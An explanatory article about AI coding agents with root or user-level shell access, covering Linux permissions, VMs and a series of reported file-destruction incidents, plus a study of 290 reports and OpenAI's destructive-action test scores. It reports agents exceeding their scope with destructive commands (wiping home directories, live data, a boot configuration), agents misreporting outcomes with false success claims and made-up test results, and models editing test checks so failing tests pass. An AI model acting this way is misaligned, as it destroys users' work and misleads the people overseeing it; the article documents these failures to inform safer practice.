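# Giving a Self-Modifying AI Agent Root Access to a Virtual Machine: File Damage, Sandboxing and Rollback

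## What does an agent gain when it is given root on a virtual machine?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can choose and carry out actions as well as answer questions. Many agents write software. They read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and install whatever the tests need, mostly through the same command line a human programmer would use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as the dominant category among agents that run on people's own computers, with millions of users for products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

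An AI agent that runs commands on a computer can do whatever the operating system permits those commands to do. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, the administrator account, called root, has the widest permissions, and ordinary file permissions do not restrict it. Giving root to a program that makes mistakes is reckless on a machine full of someone's work. It is much easier to justify inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that its owner can delete and replace, and some companies do this by design. Some agents can also edit their own code or stored instructions, and root lets them bypass file permissions that might otherwise have prevented those changes.

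### The agent loop

The language model only produces text. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code explains that the model requests a tool, and the tool acts on the machine. A program called the harness sends the conversation to the model, runs the tool calls that come back, and returns the results to the model.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it for Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, the current directory and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model's reply names the tool "shell" and the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs that command as an ordinary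 process on the user's computer, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message to the user and no tool call.

The shell tool matters most for file damage. Its definition in Codex has fields for a command, a directory to run it in and a time limit, and doesn't restrict what the command may be. Harnesses also offer built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files. The harness runs these with its own code, so it can check each path before it acts. But it passes the text of a shell command to the shell, which starts whatever programs the text names, and those programs can start others. A single `make`, which builds a project from its source code, may launch hundreds of processes that neither the model nor the user named.

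Such a run can last hundreds of cycles, according to both Bolin and Zhong et al. In each cycle the model works only from the text so far, so its only information about the machine is what commands print. This can be very little. For example, `rm`, the standard Linux command for deleting files, prints nothing when it succeeds.

### Whose rights a command has

Linux treats an agent as a set of ordinary processes, each with a user ID, a number that it normally inherits from the process that started it. When a person logs in and starts the harness from a terminal, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts `rm`, and all of these processes carry that person's user ID. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes the inheritance as total, with no separate identity for an agent that acts on the developer's behalf. The kernel, the core of the operating system through which every file access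 passes, cannot distinguish a command that a person typed from one that a model wrote.

For each file, the kernel stores an owner, a group and three sets of permission bits, which apply to the owner, the group and everybody else. According to Debian's Linux manual, the three bits in each set give permission to read, write and execute the file, and on a directory the execute bit gives permission to search it. Deleting a file changes the directory that lists it, so a process needs write permission on the directory rather than on the file.

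On one desktop computer, the listing for the newest kernel file reads `-rw------- 1 root root`, which means that root owns the file and can read and write it, and no other account can do either. System directories such as `/bin`, `/etc` and `/boot` normally belong to root too, though any account can read most of their contents. A home directory belongs to its user, who can do anything in it.

Root is the account with user ID 0. According to *capabilities(7)* in the Linux man-pages, processes with this ID bypass all of the kernel's permission checks, while every other process undergoes them in full. An administrator needs this exemption to install system software, back up every user's files, change a file's owner and repair incorrect permissions. If the checks also applied to the administrator, some mistakes would be impossible to fix.

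Linux has long divided root's power into units, named capabilities, and the list shows how far that power extends beyond files. One capability skips the read, write and execute checks. Others allow a process to

- change the owner of any file, or stop any other process;
- mount filesystems and reconfigure the network, including the firewall;
- load new code into the kernel itself;
- reboot the machine, or switch off the kernel's audit log.

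A process that runs as root on an ordinary system holds all of these privileges. An administrator can instead give a program only one or two of them, so that a fault in the program does less harm.

An ordinary account usually gets root access through `sudo`. If the system's configuration permits it, a user can type `sudo` in front of a command to run that one command as root. `sudo` normally asks for the user's password first, so an agent without the password can't use it. Some owners turn off the password prompt for convenience, and the agent can then run a command as root just by adding `sudo`.

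### Hosts, guests and containers

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel and disk. A program called a hypervisor runs it on a physical machine. The physical machine's operating system is the host, and the one inside the VM is the guest. Root in the guest has user ID 0 in the guest's kernel, but this gives it no rights on the host. The guest's disk is often a single large file on the host.

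A container is lighter than a VM. It is a group of processes that have their own view of files and the network but share the host's kernel, so a root process in a container makes its requests to the same kernel that runs everything else on the machine. "Sandbox" is a broader term for any enforced limit on what a program can read, write or reach, and both VMs and containers can serve as one. A snapshot is a saved state of a filesystem or a whole machine that someone can restore later.

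### Ways of granting access

The simplest way to run an agent is from the user's own account on their own laptop. The agent can then read and change whatever the user can, including documents, photographs and login keys as well as the project files. This is still a risk with recent models. In July 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux wrote that most often the users had turned on Codex's full-access mode without sandboxing, and the model had mistakenly deleted the home directory, which an ordinary account has permission to do.

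If the same account can also use `sudo`, the agent gains control of the system as well as the user's files. People do not always choose this deliberately, because the first account on a personal Linux machine usually has `sudo` rights and an agent started from it inherits them.

The traditional Unix way to limit an agent is to give it a separate account without `sudo`. In the Hacker News discussion *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, one commenter proposed this and argued that the agent could then damage only its own home directory. Others replied that it could still read any file that is readable by all accounts, and write to any that is writable by all. The first commenter answered that his organisation safely runs Linux machines with hundreds of accounts, and asked why anyone would leave important files writable by all. The question is fair for a university server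 with a paid administrator, but the owner of a personal laptop may never have checked the file permissions. Still, a separate account is free and keeps the agent from deleting the user's home directory, provided that the directory's permissions are closed to other accounts. The drawbacks are that the agent cannot install system software and that someone has to arrange shared access to the project.

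The remaining option is root inside a disposable VM. Chris McCord, who created the Phoenix web framework, released such a service at the cloud company Fly.io in June 2025. In *Phoenix.new*, McCord writes that the user works in a browser and shares a root shell with the agent on an "ephemeral virtual machine". According to InfoQ's *Phoenix.new Launches Remote Agent-Powered Dev Environments for Elixir* (2025), the agents can install packages, launch servers and run tests without touching the local machine.

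Fly.io has since gone further with Sprites, which also give a root shell on a Linux VM but keep their disk between sessions until the owner deletes them (Mackey, 2026, *Code And Let Live*). Willison noted that they come with Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI already installed. Mackey complains that on throwaway machines, the agent has to rebuild its whole working environment for every task. He admits he has something to sell, but anyone who has waited for a project's dependencies to install will recognize the problem.

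### What people want root for

Installing software is the most common reason to give an agent root. Any agent can add a library to a project's list of dependencies without it, but installing an operating system package, with a tool such as Ubuntu's `apt`, requires writing to directories that belong to root. McCord gives the example of a user whose data is in a MySQL database, where the agent installs a MySQL client and continues. Without root, it would have to stop and ask or look for a workaround.

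Root also helps an agent set up services. A program needs one of root's capabilities to listen on the low-numbered network ports that web servers traditionally use, and a service that starts with the machine normally needs an entry in a system directory. Repairs often need root too, because root usually owns the broken configuration file and many of the logs that would explain the fault.

All of this is easy for a human administrator, but slow. McCord recalls a talk in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that he got an application's code working with an agent in an afternoon, then took a week to get it online. Phoenix.new is meant to shorten that week. Its agent starts the application, watches the logs and works on errors as they appear, even with nobody present. McCord is promoting his own product, so his account doesn't establish how well the agent does this work, but Linux does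 require root for much of it.

### A deletion without root and an upgrade with it

Two accidents show what an ordinary account protects and what it leaves exposed.

On 21 October 2025 the developer Mike Wolak filed issue 10077 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository, reporting that the agent had deleted every file he owned on his machine. The evidence is his account alone, relayed by Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents and so has an interest in publicising such incidents. Claude Code had run `rm -rf`, which deletes directories and their contents without asking for confirmation, starting from the top of the filesystem. Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* calls this top directory, written `/`, the root directory, but it has nothing to do with the root account. The agent did not have root's rights. The logs showed thousands of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`,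 where the kernel compared Wolak's user ID with the permissions and refused. The kernel had no ground for refusing to delete the files Wolak owned. He had not switched off Claude Code's approval prompts.

The other case is older and involved a far weaker model than current ones. In September 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent he had built to connect from his laptop to a desktop computer on his home network. The harness was a Python script of a few hundred lines around Anthropic's Claude. He told The Register that he expected the agent to find the machine and stop, and Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* quotes that report at length. His account on the desktop had `sudo` rights, and his login keys let the agent in without a password.

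Shlegeris's published log, *agent_log.txt* (bshlgrs, 2024), records the agent's commands. After connecting, the agent checked the disk, memory and running processes, which nobody had asked about. It then read the system log with `sudo`, checked for updates and began installing them, including a new kernel. Shlegeris's standing instructions permitted something like this, since he had told the model that it did not need to ask before installing software and should continue without the user wherever it could.

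After a restart the desktop was still running its old kernel. The agent remarked that the new kernel was unexpectedly missing from the list of installed packages, but it went on to regenerate the configuration of the boot loader, the program that starts the kernel. The output listed a matching initrd, the small temporary filesystem that many Linux systems need to reach their main disk, for each of the two older kernels but not for the new one. The agent declared the update a success and rebooted, and the desktop did not come back up. The missing initrd is the likely cause, although the log ends before anyone has looked at the desktop's screen. About ten minutes had passed since the agent first logged in. Shlegeris had been watching for at least part of that time, and wrote that he was "amused enough to just let it continue".

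Wolak lost his files, while the kernel kept the agent out of his system directories. Shlegeris reported that a computer would not boot, but he reported no lost files. A desktop in that state usually still has its owner's data on the disk, and someone can start it from a USB stick and copy the data off.

Unix file permissions were designed for shared computers, where they protected the system and kept users out of each other's files. They still do this, but on a personal machine they guard most strictly the files that are easiest to replace. Anyone can download Ubuntu again, but the only copy of fifteen years of photographs may be in the user's home directory, where an agent running under the user's account can change or delete anything. Withholding root therefore does very little to protect the files the user would miss most. It is still sensible on a laptop, because an agent with root could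 also destroy other users' files and any backup on the same machine that the ordinary account cannot alter.

An agent given root in an empty VM gains the power to ruin a system that nobody needs to keep, as long as the hypervisor prevents root in the guest from reaching the host. If Wolak's command had run as root in such a VM, the kernel would have blocked almost nothing, and the command would have destroyed the guest system as well as the files. The owner would then have deleted the VM and made another, which takes a second or two with Sprites, according to Mackey's figures. Recovering from Shlegeris's upgrade would have taken about as long.

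All of that depends on the VM containing nothing valuable, and someone has to keep it that way. Wolak's Ubuntu ran under WSL2, the Windows feature that runs Linux inside a lightweight virtual machine, so his agent was already in a VM, along with his files. McCord invites users to give the agent the address of a database or authorise it to access a team's private code, and the agent doesn't need root to do anything that such access allows. Mackey uses a Sprite to run the program that manages his children's devices, and the program's database is on it too. He had run it there for a month when he wrote, and saw no reason ever to stop.

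## How does moving or deleting files go wrong?

File permissions limit which files a command can destroy, but they don't stop an agent from specifying the wrong ones. The agents in the cases below were doing routine chores, such as tidying an old repository or moving the contents of a folder. Each ran a valid command that affected files nobody had asked the agent to touch. Almost every account comes from the person who lost the files, usually in a post on Reddit, X or GitHub. The exception is a group of deletions in July 2026 that OpenAI investigated and explained.

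### Moves into a folder that does not exist

The `mv` command on Linux and macOS and the `move` command on Windows can both move or rename a file, depending on the destination. If the destination is an existing folder, the file goes into it and keeps its name. If nothing exists there, the last part of the destination becomes the file's new name. The tldr reference page *move* lists both uses of the Windows command.

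Suppose an agent tries to move `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt` from their folder into a new folder beside it, `archive`. Its command to create `archive` fails, but it doesn't detect the failure and moves the files one at a time.

| Command | Still in the original folder | What `archive` is now |
|---|---|---|
| `mv a.txt ../archive` | `b.txt`, `c.txt` | a file with the contents of `a.txt` |
| `mv b.txt ../archive` | `c.txt` | a file with the contents of `b.txt` |
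| `mv c.txt ../archive` | nothing | a file with the contents of `c.txt` |

The first command renames `a.txt` to `archive`. The second replaces that file, and the third replaces it again. On Linux the commands normally print nothing, and the original folder ends up empty, just as it would after a successful move. According to Microsoft, the Windows `move` command prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file, unless it runs from a batch script (a file of commands that Windows executes in sequence). Essential Books' *move* gives the same exception for a rename onto an existing file.

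In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, lost a folder of coding experiments after asking Google's Gemini CLI to move its contents into a new folder. Slashdot quotes the agent's later explanation that its command to create the new folder "likely failed silently". *Remediation*, Jack Vanlightly's essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, reconstructs the rest from the session transcript. The agent ran commands to move the files one by one into the missing folder, listed the original folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, all but one of the files were reportedly overwritten.

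Some of this is doubtful. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had used AI to help analyse the commands. He blames a single command, `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file in the folder. In a Hacker News thread reproduced on the site frontpage, one commenter replied that Windows rejects this command when the destination folder is missing, with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another showed that moving several files to a destination that doesn't exist also fails on Linux. A third pointed out that the overwriting should have left one file named after the new folder, but the agent's listing of the desktop showed no such file.

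The hazard is real when files are moved one at a time, as Vanlightly says they were, but it may not be what destroyed Gupta's files. The agent couldn't find out, because the destination was outside the project directory and, according to Gemini's message to Gupta, its security settings prevented it from searching there.

### What the shell does before `rm` starts

A shell rewrites a command before running it. It replaces `~` with the path of the user's home directory and `$NAME` with the value of the variable NAME. On Unix systems it also replaces `*` with the names of all matching files. Spaces separate arguments, and quotation marks turn off some or all of these replacements. `rm` receives only the final list of paths, so it cannot distinguish a path written out in the command from one the shell filled in.

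In December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* reproduces the command as `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three arguments are project folders and the fourth is the home directory. According to Docker, the user lost documents, years of project files and the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords. The command also deleted Claude Code's login, so the agent could no longer connect to its model.

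The only evidence is one user's post. Its diagnosis, which Willison (2025) quoted the next day, is Claude's own reading of the user's log. Nobody has established why the model added `~/`. Docker offers several guesses, including that the model took "clean up" to include the home directory. Docker also blames the trailing slash, but `~` without a slash refers to the same directory.

GitHub issue 12637, dated 28 November 2025, describes a session in which Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. Such folders can appear when a path like `~/project` reaches a program without passing through a shell, because the kernel treats the tilde as an ordinary character. The agent later tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, but the shell expanded the tilde to the path of the home directory, and `rm` deleted that instead. `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the folder, because the shell expands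 a tilde only at the start of a word. Docker's summary of the incident relies on the user's report.

In the statement that Willison quoted, Sottiaux said that the mistaken deletions in July 2026 most often began when GPT-5.6 tried to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory. `$HOME` is the environment variable that holds the path of the home directory, where many programs keep their settings. A programmer can test a program without disturbing the real settings by pointing `$HOME` at an empty temporary directory, running the test and deleting that directory afterwards.

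Sottiaux's statement doesn't identify the faulty step, but the override could fail in at least two ways. A variable set in one shell disappears when that shell exits, and a harness may start a new shell for every command. If one command sets HOME to `/tmp/test` and the next runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` in a new shell, that shell expands `$HOME` to the real home directory. Writing `HOME=/tmp/test rm -rf "$HOME"` as a single command also fails, because the shell expands `$HOME` before the new value takes effect.

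The best-known victim was the investor Matt Shumer, who reported the loss on 10 July 2026, the day after GPT-5.6 came out. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the agent had started a sub-agent to review its work, and the sub-agent expanded `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Shumer stopped it after it had deleted most of his files. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* uses Sottiaux's statement to explain this case. That is plausible, but OpenAI described a handful of reports together, and the details of what happened on Shumer's Mac still come only from him.

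An empty variable can do more damage than one with the wrong value. On 19 July 2026, Claude Code was clearing a web application's cache for a heritage project of the Mythic Society in Bengaluru. It wrote a command in which a second shell was meant to run `rm -rf "$1"/*`, replacing `$1` with the path of each cache folder. But the agent had wrapped the text in double quotation marks, so the first shell replaced `$1` too early, when it was empty. The second shell therefore received `rm -rf ""/*`, which refers to everything directly under `/`, the top of the filesystem. The usual Linux version of `rm` refuses to delete `/` itself, but it does not block `/*`, because the shell turns that into a list of ordinary directories before `rm` runs.

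The deletion ran for four minutes and reached the Windows drives visible from the Linux system. The command discarded its error messages, so no "Permission denied" from the kernel would have appeared. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* puts the loss at roughly 15% of the society's records. It draws on a GitHub issue and the account of the project's director, Udaya Kumar P L.

Some quoting errors are specific to Windows. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* cites a Reddit user's report that a misplaced backslash in a clean-up script erased a whole drive instead of Python's cache folders.

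### Links into live data

A junction is a type of Windows link that points to a folder elsewhere on the disk. Most programs open a junction as if it were that folder, so the same files appear in two places although the disk holds only one copy. Deleting the files that appear inside a junction therefore deletes the originals, while removing only the junction leaves them intact.

In September 2026 a developer posted on Reddit about a set of repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. He had told Claude Code to copy the files, test the repairs on the copies and leave the live files alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. In places the mirror contained junctions, 614 in all, that led back to the live files instead of copies.

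The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear it out first. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the script's safeguards against deleting linked folders covered only the junctions, not the folders nested below them.

A script can easily delete live data through a junction even if it checks whether each item is a junction. Suppose `mirror\data` is a junction to `live\data`, which contains a folder called `2024`. The script will skip `mirror\data` itself, but it will then reach `mirror\data\2024`, which is an ordinary folder inside the live data, and delete it. The standard `rm -r` on Linux avoids this by removing links without following them. A program that an agent has just written has this protection only if the agent included it.

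The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 were live. The live files included most of the project's Git repository, where the version-control program Git keeps every saved version. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the script had deleted the objects that held their contents. The developer admitted that he had not been using GitHub properly, and apparently no copy existed elsewhere. Both TechRadar articles depend on the post, which is no longer on Reddit.

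### A test that deleted what it was protecting

Sebastien Guillemot, a developer who often uses agents, was tired of the junk they left in `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files. In August 2026 he asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and clean up when the agent finished. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Fable started a review of its own code, and that Anthropic's harness flagged the script as risky and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

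Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would recognise `/tmp` and the home directory as places it must never delete. The script recognised both, but the test's cleanup step reused the variable name that had held the directories under test, so it deleted the home directory.

Guillemot's actual code may have looked quite different, but a few lines of shell script are enough to reproduce the fault:

```
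target=$(mktemp -d)              # make a scratch folder
for target in /tmp "$HOME"; do   # reuse the name for the test
    is_protected "$target" || echo "test failed"
done
rm -rf "$target"                 # delete the scratch folder?
```

The first line stores the path of a scratch folder in `target`. The loop then sets `target` to `/tmp` and then to the home directory. A shell variable keeps its last value when a loop ends, so the final line deletes the home directory instead of the scratch folder. The safeguard, `is_protected`, works correctly, but the final line doesn't call it.

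Guillemot noticed and stopped the process too late to save the 700 GB directory, which held a week of work. The article gives his account without confirmation from Anthropic. It also suggests that the switch to a weaker model probably contributed, since Fable might have caught the repeated name. But Fable was the model running in the Mythic Society's case, according to The CyberSec Guru, and GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's newest model when it deleted Shumer's files. A stronger model may make such mistakes less often, but these reports give no reason to expect it to stop entirely.

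### Why deleted files often stay lost

On a Unix filesystem, a file consists of blocks of data, a record of where those blocks are, and one or more names that lead to the record. `rm` removes a name, an operation called unlinking. Renaming a file to a name already in use also unlinks the old file from that name. Once a file's last name is gone and no program has it open, the filesystem marks its blocks as free. The data remains until something writes over it, so recovery programs can sometimes find deleted files by searching the free blocks.

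Recovering deleted files works best on a traditional hard disk that nobody has used since the deletion. A running computer constantly writes logs, browser caches and other data to its disk, and each write may overwrite free blocks that still hold the deleted data. An agent that keeps working after the deletion adds more writes, as does an owner who downloads a recovery program to the same disk.

Solid-state disks make recovery harder still. Flash memory must be erased before it can store new data, so writes are faster if the disk's controller erases unused blocks in advance. The operating system identifies these blocks with a command called TRIM. The controller erases them later, but many disks return zeros for them as soon as TRIM arrives.

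Udaya tried two recovery programs, Recuva and EaseUS, on the Mythic Society's disk. They could list the names of the deleted files, because the filesystem's index was still readable, but the contents came back as zeros. The CyberSec Guru concludes that the disk had physically erased the data during the four-minute deletion. The result would look the same if the disk still held the data and was only returning zeros, but ordinary software couldn't recover the files in either case.

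Files deleted from a modern Mac probably can't be recovered from the disk, because Macs use solid-state disks with TRIM by default. Some Linux machines send TRIM in a weekly batch, so an owner who switches the machine off quickly may still have the data. Docker's claim that there is "no recovery path" on a solid-state disk with TRIM is too strong for those machines.

The desktop's Trash doesn't help either, because file managers put deleted files there but `rm` doesn't. In early 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop. According to Docker, he had given it permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photographs. They weren't in the Trash, but he got them back because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Guillemot also recovered most of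 his data, from Git, the package manager Nix and the logs of his agent sessions. Both men relied on copies that the deletion had missed, and nobody in these cases is reported to have recovered files from the free blocks.

### Checking the target first

Vanlightly thinks that in the Gemini case, the agent's internal picture of the disk no longer matched what was on it. The agent acted as if every command had succeeded and the files were in their new folder. When Gupta asked it to undo the move, it looked for that folder, which may never have existed. Vanlightly therefore doubts that an agent in this state should attempt a repair, since it would rely on the same mistaken picture that caused the damage.

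In most of the other cases too, the agent acted on an assumption about the disk that it could easily have checked, but didn't. The stray `~/` fits this pattern least well, because nobody knows how the model interpreted it. Even so, reading the expanded command would have revealed the mistake.

| Case | What the agent assumed | What would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | the new folder existed | testing for the folder, or refusing to overwrite |
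| Stray `~/` | unknown | printing the arguments after expansion |
| Folder named `~` | `~` meant the folder | resolving the path |
| `$HOME` in Codex | HOME held a temporary path | comparing the resolved path with the real home directory |
| Mythic Society | `$1` held a cache folder | a dry run that printed each command, or a rule against empty variables |
| Junctions | the mirror held only copies | counting the targets and resolving each one |
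| Guillemot | the variable still held the scratch folder | printing it, or running the clean-up through the safeguard |

For moves, the check can be part of the command. `mkdir archive && mv a.txt archive/` runs the move only if the first command has created the folder. With the slash at the end, both Windows and Linux report an error if the folder doesn't exist. Commenters in the frontpage thread recommend the Linux option `--no-clobber`, which stops `mv` from replacing an existing file. In the three-file example, `a.txt` would still become a file called `archive`, but `b.txt` and `c.txt` would stay where they were. The option `--backup` keeps a copy of any file that `mv` replaces.

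Deletions need a dry run, in which a command lists what it would delete without deleting it. The crudest version replaces `rm -rf` with `echo`, and it would have been enough to reveal the mistake on the Reddit user's Mac. The shell would still have expanded `~/`, so the output would have ended with the full path of the home directory. In the junction case, counting the listed files would have been enough, because the agent expected to clear a mirror of 7,332 files and the dry run would have listed more than seven times that many.

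A dry run is only useful if it finds its targets the same way as the real deletion. Many listing tools skip links. If the agent had checked the mirror with one of these and then deleted it with a script that followed the junctions, the list would have looked harmless because it left out the files behind them. `$HOME` may also have different values in the shell where the agent prints it and the shell where it runs the deletion, so it is safer to resolve the path once, check it, and delete exactly that path.

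Resolving the path would not have protected Shumer's files, because the command in his report already contained the full path of his home directory. Stopping it would have required checking that path against a short list of directories that no clean-up should remove. OpenAI seems to have moved in this direction. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), relaying The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion before running it. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told the agent not to reuse system variables such as HOME, and gave its models further safety training. Both are second-hand summaries, and neither gives figures on how well the changes work.

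Watching the agent is a poor replacement for any of this. Shumer and Guillemot each saw what was happening and stopped it, but by then each had lost most of a home directory. The junction script was deleting more than 500 files a second.

Where the check runs also matters. An agent that has to remember to check before deleting will sometimes forget, and Guillemot's safeguard was useless because one line bypassed it. A check in the harness is harder to skip, but it can inspect only the text of a shell command. The junction script picked its targets while running, after the harness had passed the command on.

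## How common is the damage, and how often is it recovered?

There is no good public estimate of how often an agent destroys files it should have left alone. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports for what they call the first systematic study of the problem. The reports give a fair idea of what the damage looks like, but not of how often it happens. OpenAI has tested its own models for destructive actions since late 2025. The models' scores mostly rose until April 2026, then slipped in July.

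### The 290 reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The dataset excludes duplicates and any case in which the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

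Of the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues studied, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 describe exploits in which somebody demonstrated a working attack, and 83 describe weaknesses, meaning flaws that had not yet been shown to hurt anyone. They based their impact figures on the 207 incidents and exploits, but used all 290 reports to analyse causes.

The authors first read 100 of the reports and worked out the categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the authors compared its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed the rest by hand and refined the definitions as they went. This is a sensible way to label so many reports, though some labels require guessing, for example at what a model was trying to do in a session described only by an unhappy user.

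### What was lost and what came back

| | Share of reports in which the answer is known |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | overwrote files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where the harm fell | inside the project 58%, system files 15%, user files 14%, secrets 13% |
| How the agent reacted | carried on unaware 68%, apologised 21%, misreported what had happened 11% |
| When the user noticed | immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
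| Whether the harm was recoverable | easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, partly or not at all 40% |

Each row excludes reports where that detail is unknown, so the denominators differ and none exceeds 207. The 40% in the last row therefore represents at most 83 reports.

Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion. Agents replaced source files with placeholder stubs, cut files down to zero bytes or filled them with invented data. An overwritten file keeps its name and location, so a directory listing can look normal afterwards.

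The damage extended beyond the project in 42% of cases. While installing an MCP server, a program that gives agents extra tools, one agent corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, along with the configuration and login tokens for every other server. Another tried to fix a missing header file and removed the entire toolchain, the programs that turn source code into a working application.

The agent's own account is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. In one report, the agent claimed "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The 11% who got false accounts were told that bugs had been fixed when none had, or were given made-up test results or recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call this lying. Made-up recovery steps are especially dangerous after a deletion, because following them may overwrite data that was still recoverable.

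The recovery figures depend at least as much on the user as on the agent. Recovery was easy when a command such as `git checkout` could restore a saved version of the file, and harder when the user had to go through backups. The unrecoverable 40% consists of 23% with total loss, for example of personal data without a backup, and 17% with partial loss, such as work not yet committed to Git. The owner of a leaked password or key can replace it but can't undo the leak.

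### What the model got wrong

The paper identifies the model as a cause in 168 of the 290 reports. In 130 of these, the model took an action that didn't match what the user wanted. The paper divides those 130 reports into three overlapping groups.

- **Wrong goal (76 reports).** The model did something other than the task. Some models deleted files that the user had asked them to archive or rename. Others changed the checks in a failing test so that the test would pass, and left the program broken.
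- **Wrong scope (50 reports).** The model understood the task but went too far. Asked to delete only the files it had created, one deleted all the project's code.
- **Incorrect tool use (27 reports).** The model had the right task and the right scope but got the command wrong, as with the folder named `~`.

These add up to 153 because one report can belong to several groups. The overlap is even larger among failures of the model, the harness and the user. The paper identifies a harness failure in 218 reports, usually a guardrail that missed the action or a policy that didn't suit the task, and a failure of user review in 105.

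A dry run catches badly formed commands fairly well, but these are the smallest group. It helps much less when the plan itself is wrong, because the printed list will match the plan. Somebody who knows what the user asked for has to read the list to catch the mistake.

### Why complaints give no rate

We can't calculate a failure rate from public complaints, because they don't include the total number of sessions or commands. There is also no reason to think that most people who lose a file write about it in public, so the 158 incidents may not be all that happened in just over two years. If they were, damage would be extremely rare, since coding agents have millions of users.

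The counts can't be used to rank the products either. Claude Code has about three times as many reports as Gemini, but it may also have more users, or users who do riskier work. Most of the reports come from GitHub, so a product that handles complaints there will probably appear more often than one that handles them by private email.

People are also more likely to post about dramatic losses than about mistakes they undid with one Git command, so the unrecoverable share of all accidents is probably well below 40%. But users can't report damage they haven't noticed, so the figure of 83% who noticed immediately is too high. The cases in which the user never noticed come from security researchers and typically involve stolen credentials.

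The collection ends before the GPT-5.6 deletions of July 2026, and its oldest reports concern models that few people still use. The authors also built a filesystem that lets users undo an agent's changes, and they use the study to argue for it. That may have influenced which questions they asked, but it's no reason to distrust the counts.

### OpenAI's test for destructive actions

Controlled tests can measure a failure rate because the tester knows how many times the model tried. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a document describing the model's safety testing, introduced such a test.

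OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the session. If a user corrects a line in a file while the agent is working on it, the agent finds a change it didn't make and may restore the old version or run `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes to every file that Git tracks.

OpenAI addressed this during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for desired behaviour. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them. The new test measures whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. Scores run from 0 to 1 and presumably give the share of attempts in which the model did so.

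| Model | Avoidance score | Date of the card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, later run | 0.88 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | July 2026 |

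OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training, but the score barely changed. It rose sharply with the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company had also added instructions to the Codex harness telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the prompt rather than the model.

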